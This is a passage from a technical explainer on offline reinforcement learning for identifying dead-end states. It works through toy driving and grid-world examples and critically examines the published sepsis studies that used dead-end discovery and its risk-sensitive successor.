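So far, the drivers' choices have depended only on what the log records, but in practice people often react to unrecorded things too. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and its outcome. When there is one, the association between action and outcome in the log may differ from the effect of taking the action.

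For example, suppose half the cars that reach (3, 3) have worn brakes that do nothing at speed 3. The drivers can feel this, but the log does not record it. Drivers with good brakes use them and stop, while the others hold their speed and crash. Every car in the log that braked survived, so a learner would conclude that p*(3, 3) = 0. But a policy based only on distance and speed can do no better than always braking, which fails for half the cars, so p*(3, 3) = 0.5 for such policies.

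The learner's estimate of p_log is now below p*, so it is no longer a valid upper bound. A recovery now shows only that some car at (3, 3) could survive, though the state is a dead-end for a car with worn brakes. Confounding can also make a good action look harmful. If a hospital gives a drug only to its sickest patients, they may die more often than its other patients even though the drug helps them.

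Pessimism about rare actions does not solve this problem, because the misleading action may be common. In the example, half the drivers braked. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, cannot correct for hidden confounders in offline data.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that the usual assumption of no hidden confounders cannot be tested in practice. However, the way the data were collected can guarantee it. If a known controller chose every action using only recorded information, possibly with some randomness, nothing hidden influenced its choices. An autopilot's log can meet this condition, but a human driver's usually does not.

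A learner that knows what causes what can sometimes estimate an action's effect from the log despite confounding. It can do so, for example, when the action's whole effect passes through a recorded intermediate step that the hidden factor does not influence directly. Bareinboim and colleagues give general rules for deciding when this is possible. The rules require a causal diagram, which the learner generally has to get from somewhere other than the log.

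Without such knowledge, the log may still provide a range. In the example, half of the cars braked and survived. If every driver had braked, at least that half would have survived, and perhaps all of them, so the failure probability of always braking is between 0 and 0.5. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cautious approach that reports such ranges and adopts a policy only if even its lowest plausible value is good enough. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the recorded choices, then choose the policy with the best worst-case result. Their conclusions depend on the assumed limit.

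### Losing the decisive moment

Researchers lose some information when they prepare the recorded data. Many offline methods cut long trajectories into short windows to make training more stable. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct cases where the shortening makes a good choice indistinguishable from a fatal one, even with unlimited data.

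In the simplest case, the agent's first action determines whether it will succeed or fail, but the result appears only after a long series of steps that look the same either way. If every training window starts after the first action and ends before the result, both choices produce identical windows. In a second version, the two branches contain different states, but the learner's representation doesn't distinguish them.

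In another of their examples, the reward leads the agent into a trap. At each step, a greedy action earns 1 and a patient action earns 0, but a single greedy action brings a large penalty at the end, just beyond the window. A learner that maximises the reward within the window therefore always chooses the greedy action, and its loss can be arbitrarily large.

Even records of single steps would be enough if they included the first action and the result and kept the two branches distinct, because the learner could then work backward from one record to the next. Cropping is most dangerous when failure comes long after the decisive mistake, as it does for the robot in the locked room. For the car, a moderately long window would contain both the mistake and the failure.

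### Coverage and assumptions about structure

Theorists measure coverage by dividing how often a policy would take each action in each state by how often that combination appears in the log. The coverage coefficient C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a policy visits (3, 3) as often as the logged drivers did and always brakes there. The ratio for braking there is 50 if 2% of those drivers braked, and infinite if none did.

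*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that covering one optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for offline learning. The data needed grow in proportion to C, which measures how poorly the log covers that policy, and reliable improvement is impossible when C is infinite. Steier therefore recommends estimating coverage before using a learned policy, and collecting more data where coverage is poor.

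A log that covers one good policy can be enough to prove that a state is viable, but proving that a state is a dead-end requires coverage of everything the agent could do from there. This is closer to what *A Tutorial* (2025) calls all-policy coverage, a much stronger condition. A log can therefore contain enough data to teach an agent to drive safely without proving most dead-ends.

When there are too many states to visit individually, the learner also has to generalise, usually by choosing a value function from a limited set of candidates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that good coverage is not enough for efficient learning, even if the set contains the correct function. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that when the log covers only the best policy, efficient learning can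 fail even under a stronger condition called Bellman completeness. Under this condition, updating any candidate by one step of look-ahead gives another function available to the learner.

In a construction by Liu and colleagues, the agent's first action leads to one of two places, each with a possible reward of 1. In one place, the log shows how to get the reward. In the other, one of two untried actions earns it, and the log does not show which. Both places have the same value under the best policy, but the learner knows how to act well in only one of them, and it may need a very large log to find out which first action leads there. Similarly, two states can both have p* = 0 when the log contains an escape from only one, so the agent can know that a state has an escape without knowing how to use it.

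Assumptions about structure can make up for missing data. Jiang and Xie describe models in which values depend on a limited number of features. The log then has to cover the relevant combinations of features, and the guarantee can hold even for some actions that nobody took in a particular state. If we assume that the car's brakes reduce its speed by 1 at every speed, records of braking at speeds 1 and 2 are enough to show that (3, 3) is viable.

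This assumption rules out world B, so the learner will be confidently wrong if world B is the real one. The log cannot reveal the mistake, because the only relevant evidence would be a driver braking at speed 3.

Engineers can also prove that a state is a dead-end without seeing every action from it end in a crash, using a physical limit that applies to untried actions too. For example, if they know that no action changes the speed by more than 1, they can tell that (2, 3) is a dead-end even if nobody has ever tried to brake there.

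### Learning from successes alone

Irpan and colleagues use the fact that successful trials contain only feasible actions, while the actions in failed trials may or may not be feasible. Statisticians call learning from such data positive-unlabelled classification, because some examples are known to be positive (here, the feasible actions) and the rest have no label. If the overall share of positives is known, a learner can estimate its errors on the negatives by subtracting the contribution of the positives from the total.

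The aim is to estimate how often a policy makes a catastrophic choice. Let T be the number of steps in a trial, ε the average probability per step of the first such choice, and c the greatest probability that chance alone turns a feasible situation into a catastrophic one. Irpan and colleagues prove that the policy's success rate R satisfies

R ≥ 1 − T(ε + c)

When ε and c are both 1%, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time over 10 steps, but the lower bound on its success rate falls to zero at 50 steps.

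Irpan and colleagues' practical score is the average value that a learned value function gives to logged actions from successful trials, minus its average over logged actions from all trials. A good value function should give higher values to the actions confirmed by success. The score assumes that the log is broad enough for errors on logged actions to reflect the errors the policy would make in use, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

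The score was calculated from 4,000 recorded attempts, 40% of them successful, for 15 robot-grasping systems whose real-world success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. It explained 91% of the variation in those rates, compared with 17% for the best alternative. It did much worse when outcomes depended mostly on chance, explaining only 3% in a small artificial task where random actions replaced the agent's own 60% of the time. Even when it works well, the score ranks whole policies and does not identify which states in the failed trials were dead ends.

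## How does dead-end discovery work?

Dead-end discovery estimates the risk of each action in each state, unlike Irpan and colleagues' score. Fatemi and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019 to speed up learning by trial and error. In 2021, Fatemi and a partly different team adapted it to fixed medical records.

### Learning to cross a bridge

Suppose an agent earns a reward only at the far end of a narrow bridge. At each step, one move takes it forward and two take it over the side. Once over the side, it falls for a random length of time before the attempt ends. If it moves at random, it will cross a 15-step bridge about once in 14 million attempts. It will also waste much of its training falling, when no action makes any difference.

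The 2019 paper calls this combination of many dead-ends and distant rewards the bridge effect. In *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two members of the team, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) define it more precisely as a situation where, for any number of steps above one, an agent acting at random is more likely to enter a dead-end than to reach a reward. Their method makes the agent less likely to choose an action as evidence grows that the action leads to dead-ends. On simulated bridges of up to 15 cells, standard exploration methods could need millions of attempts, while the new method learned to cross a 25-cell bridge in fewer than 3,000.

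The agent at first treats all actions as harmless, a "presumption of innocence", and learns to avoid an action only after some attempts have ended badly. The 2021 version learns from bad outcomes already recorded in the log, so the learner causes none itself.

### The security condition

Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads directly to a dead-end, and F_D(s, a) the probability that it leads directly to failure. A policy π, which chooses action a with probability π(s, a), satisfies the security condition if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

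P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ implies π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

For example, if an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate failure, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The original condition covered only dead-ends, and the 2021 paper added immediate failure.

The condition limits risky actions rather than banning them, because an exploring agent may need to take one to reach its goal. Only an action that is certain to end badly gets a limit of zero. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri prove that ordinary Q-learning, which updates the value of each action from its observed results, still finds the best values in a finite problem if the agent keeps visiting every state that is not a dead-end. Zhang and colleagues also favour drawing the safety boundary at dead-ends, because this leaves the agent the widest range of policies to explore safely.

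A policy can satisfy the condition and still be dangerous. Suppose that 20% of the time an agent takes an action with an 80% risk of failing or entering a dead-end, and otherwise takes a harmless action. Each step then carries a 16% risk, which adds up to 83% over ten such steps.

### From the condition to a value function

The condition is hard to apply directly because P_D depends on which states are dead-ends, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the rewards that turn p* into a value function: −1 for entering a failure state, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. Let Q_D(s, a) be the highest expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of failure after that action, and p*(s) is the minimum of −Q_D(s, a) over all actions.

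After any action, there are four kinds of next state:

| Next state | Reward on arrival | Best expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| failure | −1 | 0 |
| good end, such as recovery | 0 | 0 |
| dead-end | 0 | −1 |
| any other state s′ | 0 | −p*(s′) |

Adding the two rewards in each row and weighting by the probability of that row gives, for every state and action,

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

The last term, M_D, measures the bad luck that no policy can eliminate. It is the probability that the agent survives the next step without entering a dead-end but fails later, despite making the best possible choices from then on.

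At a dead-end, Q_D is exactly −1 for every action, because every path ends in failure, which gives a reward of −1, and there are no other rewards. Conversely, if Q_D is −1 for every action, the state must be a dead-end, since any chance of avoiding failure would raise the average return above −1. Rewards are not discounted, so the delay before failure doesn't change the value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a dead-end that takes 100 steps to end in failure would have a value of only −0.37, the same as a state with a 37% risk of immediate failure.

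To make a policy secure, Fatemi and colleagues cap the probability of each action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If P_D + F_D is at least λ, then −Q_D is at least λ, because M_D cannot be negative. The cap, 1 + Q_D, is therefore at most 1 − λ. Since the cap does not depend on λ, the same cap satisfies the condition for every λ. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* describes 1 + Q_D as the "maximum hope of a positive outcome".

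These results are part of Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper. The theorem also guarantees that some threshold between −1 and 0 separates the actions certain to lead to a dead-end or failure from all others, but it doesn't give the threshold's value. On the icy road, with a speed limit of 10, the riskiest car that can still stop has p* = 0.65, so any threshold between −1 and −0.65 works. Without a speed limit, no such threshold would exist, because faster cars can have a p* arbitrarily close to 1 without being in a dead-end.

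### The icy road in numbers

Suppose again that braking on ice fails with probability 0.1, and let a standstill count as the good end. The values at two states are:

| State (d, v) | Action | P_D | F_D | M_D | Q_D | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | brake | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | −0.037 | 0.963 |
| (6, 3) | hold | 0 | 0 | 0.271 | −0.271 | 0.729 |
| (6, 3) | accelerate | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
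| (3, 3) | brake | 0.1 | 0 | 0.171 | −0.271 | 0.729 |
| (3, 3) | hold | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | accelerate | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the driver brakes at (3, 3), the attempt fails with probability 0.1 and the car moves to (0, 3), a dead-end. Otherwise it reaches (1, 2), and the next two attempts must both succeed. At least one of them fails with probability 0.19, so M_D is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. Holding the speed takes the car to the dead-end at (0, 3), and accelerating sends it straight over the edge.

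The probabilities of the three actions must add up to 1. At (6, 3) the caps add up to 1.69, so a policy can obey all of them, but at (3, 3) they add up to only 0.729, so no policy can. The security condition itself is also impossible to satisfy at (3, 3), since it allows braking at most 90% of the time and forbids the other two actions. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees nothing in such a state.

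Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's exploring agent sets the probability of each action by dividing its cap by the sum of all the caps. At (6, 3) the agent has a 57% chance of braking and a 43% chance of holding, both within the caps. At (3, 3) it always brakes, which is the right choice even though its 100% chance of braking exceeds the cap. If every cap is zero, the agent picks an action at random.

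### Rescue states and the second network

The second auxiliary decision process gives a reward of +1 for reaching a good end and 0 for everything else, again without discounting. Its value Q_R(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of reaching a good end after taking action a in state s. A state is a rescue state if some policy reaches a good end from there with certainty.

Unlike a dead-end, which an agent cannot leave whatever it does, a rescue state still requires the agent to choose well. A wrong action can take it out of the rescue region or even into a dead-end. On a dry road, for example, (3, 3) is a rescue state, but the driver still has to brake.

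Theorem 1 gives a matching rule for good outcomes. A policy that chooses each action with probability at least Q_R favours the actions that lead to rescue states or recovery. No policy can follow this rule when two actions are both certain to lead to recovery, because it would have to choose each with probability 1.

Fatemi and colleagues use Q_R mainly as a check. They train one neural network, the D-network, to estimate Q_D and another, the R-network, to estimate Q_R. If every recorded case ends in either recovery or death, the exact values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, so Q_R would add no information to Q_D if both were known exactly. But the networks' estimates may not satisfy this equation, and the method marks an action as one to avoid only if both estimates are below their thresholds. This reduces false alarms caused by an error in one network.

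The check does not help with missed alarms, because one overly optimistic network is enough to suppress a warning. The two networks are also not fully independent, because they learn from the same log. If nobody tried a treatment, both estimate its effect without data.

### Life-Gate

Fatemi and colleagues first tested the method on Life-Gate, a small grid world. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it has to get around a barrier to reach a "life gate" while avoiding "death gates". In some areas, a drift pushes it right with probability 40%, whatever action it chooses. In the dead-end area, it moves right with probability 70% and otherwise stays put, regardless of its action, until it reaches a death gate. The agent sees only its coordinates, so it gets no direct signal that it has entered this area.

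Fatemi and colleagues learned both value functions by Q-learning and stopped before the values had fully converged. They then flagged a state as a dead-end if its best Q_D was below −0.7 and its best Q_R was below 0.7. These thresholds separated most dead-ends from the other states. The exceptions came from incomplete learning. Some states in the top row of the dead-end area did not meet the thresholds, for example, and one corner outside the area had too low a recovery value. A looser threshold of −0.2 for Q_D could give an early warning while the agent might still have time to change course.

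The Q_D threshold is stricter than the Q_R threshold. A Q_D below −0.7 means a failure probability above 70%, while a Q_R below 0.7 means only one above 30%. If both estimates were exact, the Q_D threshold would decide every case. The test confirms that the construction works in a small world where the learner can store a separate value for every state and action, but a log of real decisions is much less complete.

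### What happens when the values are estimates

For each log entry (s, a, s′), the learner moves its estimate of Q_D(s, a) toward a target. The target is −1 if s′ is a failure, 0 if s′ is a good end, and otherwise the highest current estimate of Q_D for any action at s′. Repeated updates carry the effect of a recorded failure back to the earlier actions that led to it.

The weak point is the maximum, because it includes actions nobody took at s′. Suppose the learner keeps a table of values that start at 0, and no driver in the log braked at (0, 2). The estimate for braking there stays at 0, and so does the estimated value of the state, even if every car that reached it crashed. Starting the table at −1 makes the estimates pessimistic instead. A neural network estimates the values of untried actions by generalising from other states and actions, so its estimates may be too high or too low.

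Taking a maximum also favours estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose a state has 25 possible treatments, each with a true Q_D of −0.5, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then average about −0.3. Fatemi and colleagues train their networks with double DQN, a form of Q-learning that reduces this bias, but they acknowledge that the networks are probably still extrapolating beyond the data.

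Overestimated values make actions look safer than they are, so the learner misses dead-ends and sets caps too high. If the estimate at dead-ends is −(1 − ε) instead of −1, the cap in the security condition rises from 1 − λ to 1 − (1 − ε)λ. With an estimate of −0.7, a policy could choose a certainly fatal action 30% of the time.

Estimates that overstate the danger do less damage to the guarantee. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the cap still ensures security if the estimate equals −1 at every dead-end, never exceeds 0, and is never higher than the value that one step of look-ahead would compute from it. The true value of any policy meets these conditions, so a cap based on the logged doctors' true failure probability would also be secure. An estimate of −1 everywhere would be secure too, but it would forbid every action. The guarantee limits how often a policy takes dangerous actions but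 does not limit false alarms.

According to Microsoft, dead-end discovery provably requires exponentially less data than standard methods. The argument in the 2021 paper is that only the values of actions certain to lead to dead-ends or failure have to be exact, and that these values do not depend on what happens elsewhere. The learner therefore does not need to find the best treatment for every patient who can still recover. But the argument applies to a table whose values start at −1, so an untried treatment counts as fatal until there is evidence otherwise. To distinguish dangerous treatments from unfamiliar ones, a learner still needs evidence about both.

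Fatemi and colleagues add another safeguard when they apply the method to patients. They judge a state by the median of its action values, because the highest value is more likely to be an extreme error. The rule therefore flags a state when most of its actions are bad, even if some are not. At (3, 3) on ice, the three values of Q_D are −0.271, −1 and −1, so the median is −1 although the car can survive 73% of the time. On a dry road the median would also be −1, even though braking always works. With exact values, the rule would never miss a dead-end, but it would also flag states with a single way out. The alarm is useful to a driver who can still brake, but harmful if someone takes it as proof that braking is pointless.

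### Looking at the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to correct the excessive optimism. Their method, distributional dead-end discovery, estimates the whole distribution of possible returns for each action, where the earlier method estimates only the average. They keep the two reward schemes and write Z_D for the random return under the first and Z_R for the random return under the second.

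The method scores each action by its conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases. The trained network generates 1,000 sample returns, and with α = 0.1, the score is the average of the lowest 100. Users can change α after training to make the alarms more or less sensitive.

The average of the worst cases cannot exceed the average of all cases. With exact distributions, this gives

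−CVaR(Z_D) ≥ −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D

A cap of 1 + CVaR(Z_D) is therefore at least as strict as the original cap, and it also satisfies the security condition wherever a policy can keep to the new cap.

Killian and colleagues compared the two methods on Life-Gate, training both on a million transitions from an agent that started at points across the grid and acted at random. They then made 10,000 runs of two deliberately bad policies that lead into the dead-end area. The new method raised its alarm 3 steps earlier on average, and the older one often gave no adequate warning until the agent was already in that area.

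Part of this lead may come from the settings. The exact return in the first scheme can only be −1 or 0, so if p is the failure probability after an action, its score is

CVaR(Z_D) = −min(1, p/α)

With α = 0.1, the new method's threshold of −0.5 corresponds to a failure probability of 5%, while the old method's threshold of −0.15 corresponds to 15%. An alarm set to go off at a lower risk will tend to go off earlier. The comparison is only approximate because the learned distributions need not have this exact two-valued form, but exact CVaR contains no information that Q_D lacks. It also loses some, because every action with a failure probability of 10% or more scores −1, so braking at (3, 3) on ice would score the same as driving over the edge.

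The inequality also offers less protection once a network estimates the distribution. The CVaR of the learned distribution is still no higher than that distribution's average, but both may be too high. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end 80% of the time, but the network has learned a failure probability of 5%. With α = 0.1, the CVaR is −0.5, so the cap is 50%, although the security condition allows only 20%. CVaR accounts for chance among the outcomes in the learned distribution, but it does not reveal outcomes that are missing from the log.

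Killian and colleagues use a separate correction, the penalty from conservative Q-learning, for actions absent from the data. During training, it lowers the estimated values so that the networks don't overestimate the value of these actions. A weight β sets the penalty's strength, and changing β requires retraining the networks.

The penalty makes missed dead-ends less likely but can produce false alarms. A rare treatment that would save a patient may look dangerous because few doctors tried it, and its cap may then be so low that a policy hardly ever uses it. Since the penalty lowers the estimates of both networks, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. If the penalty is too strong, it can also make it harder to tell which patients are in danger. On sepsis records, Killian and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.035, and with β above 0.2 their method did worse than the 2021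 version.

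## What did dead-end discovery find in sepsis patients?

Doctors support sepsis patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Roughly 10–30% of patients still die in hospital, as do over 40% of those in septic shock, according to *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026). Treatment can also contribute to a patient's decline, which is one reason Fatemi and colleagues chose sepsis to test dead-end discovery on real records.

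Earlier researchers had mostly looked for the best treatment. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of intensive care, 16 of which tried to find the best dose of a drug. Fatemi and colleagues looked for treatments to avoid and were, to their knowledge, the first to use reinforcement learning this way.

### From hospital records to flags

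The records come from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and cover 2001 to 2012. Fatemi and colleagues selected 19,611 adults with presumed sepsis who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. Of these, 1,881 died. The data contain 44 variables, such as heart rate and blood lactate, averaged over four-hour steps. Five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible treatments per step.

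The observations from a single step contain too little information about a patient to serve as a state. Fatemi and colleagues therefore trained a separate neural network to predict the next observations, and used its 64-number summary of the patient's history as the state. The D-network and R-network use this summary to estimate how likely each treatment is to end in death or recovery.

A state gets a red flag if the median Q_D over the 25 treatments is below −0.25 and the median Q_R is below 0.75. The yellow flag uses looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. Fatemi and colleagues tested the flags on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom they had used for training:

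| Hours before the record ends | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags are rare among survivors and become more common among the other patients as death approaches. But they miss most deaths, since 60% of the patients who died had neither flag four hours before death. The earliest warnings are based on very few patients. The 48-hour percentages all fit whole numbers out of 185 patients, so the 2.7% would be five patients.

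The false-positive rates may also be somewhat too low, because Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the estimated values, and the histograms they published show the test patients.

The researchers flag individual treatments using the same thresholds. Twenty-four hours before the end, they flagged 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died and 0.6% of those given to survivors. The paper's introduction says the 12% reduce patients' chances of survival, but the flags don't show this, because a treatment is flagged when its own estimated value is low, even if every alternative is worse. In a true dead-end, all 25 treatments would be flagged, but none would reduce the patient's chances, which are already zero.

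### What happened around the first flag

Fatemi and colleagues checked whether the patients who died had been beyond help from the start. Of these patients, 89.3% had no flag during their first eight hours. The researchers looked more closely at every test patient with at least 24 hours of records before the first flag, red or yellow, and at least 16 hours after it. This group consisted of 77 survivors and 74 patients who died.

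Before the flag, survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. Afterwards both groups improved slightly, then the survivors kept improving while the non-survivors deteriorated sharply. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the groups did not differ inherently and that the flag marks a critical point.

Part of the similarity comes from how the patients were selected, because they all crossed the same threshold at the same point on the time axis. The SOFA scores are better evidence because they played no direct part in the selection, though patients with equal scores can still differ in important ways. The first flag does not mark a dead-end, since just over half of these patients survived. Fatemi and colleagues also say that there is still hope at this point.

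The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients toward dead-ends. But doctors also increase doses because a patient is getting worse. The network that summarises the patient's history receives the latest treatment as an input, so the estimates may have fallen partly because the doctors were already alarmed.

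The treatments given also had lower estimated values than the fifth best of the 25, even for survivors. According to Fatemi and colleagues, this suggests that better treatments were available. Some gap would appear even if no better treatments were available, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tend to be too high. With the same random errors as in the earlier example, the fifth best of 25 equally good treatments would look about 0.09 better than one picked at random. Doctors also rarely use some of the 25 combinations, so the networks have little data for estimating their values.

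### Earlier warnings, more alarms

Killian and colleagues tested their version, which estimates the whole distribution of returns, on 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. The data have 42 variables in hourly steps. They retrained the 2021 method on the same patients for comparison.

Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The new method has two additions, the distribution and the conservative penalty on treatments missing from the data, and Killian and colleagues tested each one separately:

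| | No penalty | Conservative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average return only (2021 method) | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Whole distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 |

The penalty alone produces 0.106 of the total gain of 0.128, or 82%. The distribution alone produces slightly more, but adding it to the penalty gains only another 0.02, so each seems to correct most of the same weakness. The penalty is a standard tool that doesn't require a theory of dead-ends.

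The test set contains only 167 deaths, so an area near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the differences between the three improved versions may be chance. The table's caption also describes the figures for the distributional versions as averages over all settings of α, the fraction of worst outcomes that the method considers, but the appendix describes them as results from the best setting. If the appendix is right, the comparison favours these versions because they have an α to choose.

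The result also depends oddly on the amount of training data. The full method scored 0.706 with a quarter of the data, 0.702 with three quarters and 0.791 with all of it. Killian and colleagues tuned the method's settings on the full data set, so those settings may work poorly with less data.

Killian and colleagues report that their method warned about 10 hours earlier on average. These early warnings came with many more alarms. The appendix gives the share of patients whom each method never flagged, from which one can work out how many flagged patients survived:

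| Method | Flagged, of those who died | Flagged, of survivors | Survivors among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 41% | 11% | 63% |
| 2023 method, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 64% |
| 2023 method, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 74% |
| 2023 method, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 83% |
| 2023 method, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 84% |

In the whole test set 86% of patients survived, so at the most cautious setting a flag gives almost no information about a patient's prospects. Killian and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the choice of α to the clinician. The older method also flags far more survivors in this table than the 2021 figures might suggest, because those figures describe single moments. The table counts a patient as flagged after one alarm at any time during the stay, so its error rate is the kind a nurse would experience.

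### Predicting death is not proving that it was unavoidable

In theory a dead-end has a Q_D of −1 for every treatment, but the red flag requires only a median below −0.25. If the estimates were exact, at that threshold half of the treatments would leave the patient at least a 75% chance of survival with the best care afterwards.

Fatemi and colleagues use a much looser threshold because their networks tend to overestimate values, so a patient may be in far more danger than an estimate of −0.25 indicates. However, their training procedure pushes the estimates in the other direction. Each batch of 64 examples consists of 62 random transitions plus two final transitions of patients who died, so deaths are more common in training than in the hospital. The estimates are therefore risk scores and should not be read as probabilities without further checks.

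Survivors provide one direct test of the red flags, because a patient who leaves intensive care alive was never in a dead-end. Four hours before the end of the record, about 60 of the patients who later died had a red flag, as did about eight survivors. So roughly one red-flagged patient in eight was certainly not in a dead-end, even that late.

For the patients who died, no such test exists. The flag rates and ROC curves measure whether flagged patients died under the care they received, but calling a state a dead-end is a claim about every treatment available to them. If an alarm flagged exactly the 100 patients who died, its area under the ROC curve would be 1 whether all 100 were beyond help or an untried treatment would have saved most of them.

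Fatemi and colleagues reply that their method differs from ordinary prediction because a value function accounts for future treatment choices, and −Q_D is provably the *lowest* achievable chance of death. This is true of the exact Q_D, but the networks only approximate it from records that cover a small part of the possible treatments. If the networks had instead learned to predict death under usual care, the published tests would not reveal it. Killian and colleagues compare their method with the 2021 version and the two partial versions, but not with an ordinary mortality predictor. That comparison would at least show whether the extra theory improves the predictions.

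Another approach is to ask doctors what would have helped. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, used 2,480 cases from ordinary hospital wards. Trained reviewers had read the charts and recorded which treatments would have been lifesaving, including any that the patient died before receiving. The reviewers can be wrong, and they did not look for dead-ends, but their labels are at least about what could have been done. Pulick and colleagues also left past treatments out of their models' inputs so that the models could not just learn the doctors' current habits.

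### Deaths that followed a decision

For patients who died, Fatemi and colleagues define "death" as the last recorded point, when death was imminent. That point can be hours or days before biological death, and the definition includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. The label therefore partly reflects a human judgement that further treatment was hopeless.

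To illustrate their method, Fatemi and colleagues published excerpts from the charts of three patients who died. In all three, staff or family discussed "comfort measures only", which means relieving pain without trying to prolong life. In one chart, a nurse mentioned this option in the same four-hour step in which the estimated values suddenly dropped. In another, a nurse noted that the patient's acid balance had improved, though the patient was still on maximum support. The family asked for comfort care eight hours later, and the patient died soon after.

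Fatemi and colleagues read these notes as confirming that dead-ends exist. The notes show that the staff's assessment of how ill these patients were matched the alarm, and the staff may well have been right. But we can't tell from the notes what would have happened if treatment had continued.

Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded state, and 30 of them would survive with full support. Doctors cannot tell which 30, and they withdraw support from 90 patients. On average, three of the 10 who keep full support survive, and the other 97 patients die. Withdrawal is not one of the 25 treatments, so the learner attributes all 97 deaths to the recorded doses of fluid and vasopressor. It estimates a 97% chance of death, when the lowest achievable chance is 70%. If the doctors withdraw support from all 100, every patient dies and the state looks like a dead-end in the log, even though 30 patients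 could have survived.

An alarm trained on such a log could also make its own predictions come true. If doctors treated a red flag as a reason to withdraw support, fewer flagged patients would survive, and the next log would seem to confirm the flags were right. A researcher could reduce the problem by treating withdrawal as a separate action, or by ending the record there without counting it as a death. The second option needs care, because patients whose support is withdrawn are usually sicker than those who continue.

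### Sicker patients get stronger drugs

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, give more than 1 microgram of vasopressor per kilogram per minute as an example of a dangerous dose, citing a 90% mortality rate among sepsis patients who receive it. The dose may be dangerous, but doctors also tend to reserve it for patients whose blood pressure does not respond to less, so mortality would be high even if the drug did no harm.

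Statisticians call this confounding by severity. The 44 variables and the summary of the patient's history should help a learner correct for it, but they leave out much of what a doctor notices at the bedside. Fang and colleagues also show that doctors give different vasopressor doses to patients with the same recorded current state. They attribute this to the patients' different histories.

Four-hour steps add to the difficulty. If a patient's blood pressure collapses in the first hour of a step and a doctor responds in the second, both events appear in the same row and their order is lost. Fatemi and colleagues note that in sepsis, treatments given within 10 to 180 minutes of suspected onset can reduce mortality. Killian and colleagues use hourly steps, which lose less of this detail. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the choice of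 step length directly.

Confounding can also distort the evaluation of methods that recommend doses. Fang and colleagues score a policy by the survival rate of the patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations. A policy that recommends very little vasopressor would score well, because the patients who received very little were mostly less ill. A 2022 editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, reports similar evidence for a method that recommends fluid volumes. Mortality was lowest among patients who had received about the recommended amount. The editorial adds that the method's clinical use remains limited until someone tests it on new patients.

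Killian and colleagues state that they make no causal claims about the effects of individual treatments, and Fatemi and colleagues leave the entanglement of treatments and outcomes for further work. Their flags could still warn that a patient is getting worse, since that requires only a good prediction, but advice to avoid a particular treatment needs a causal estimate.

### Other hospitals and the bedside

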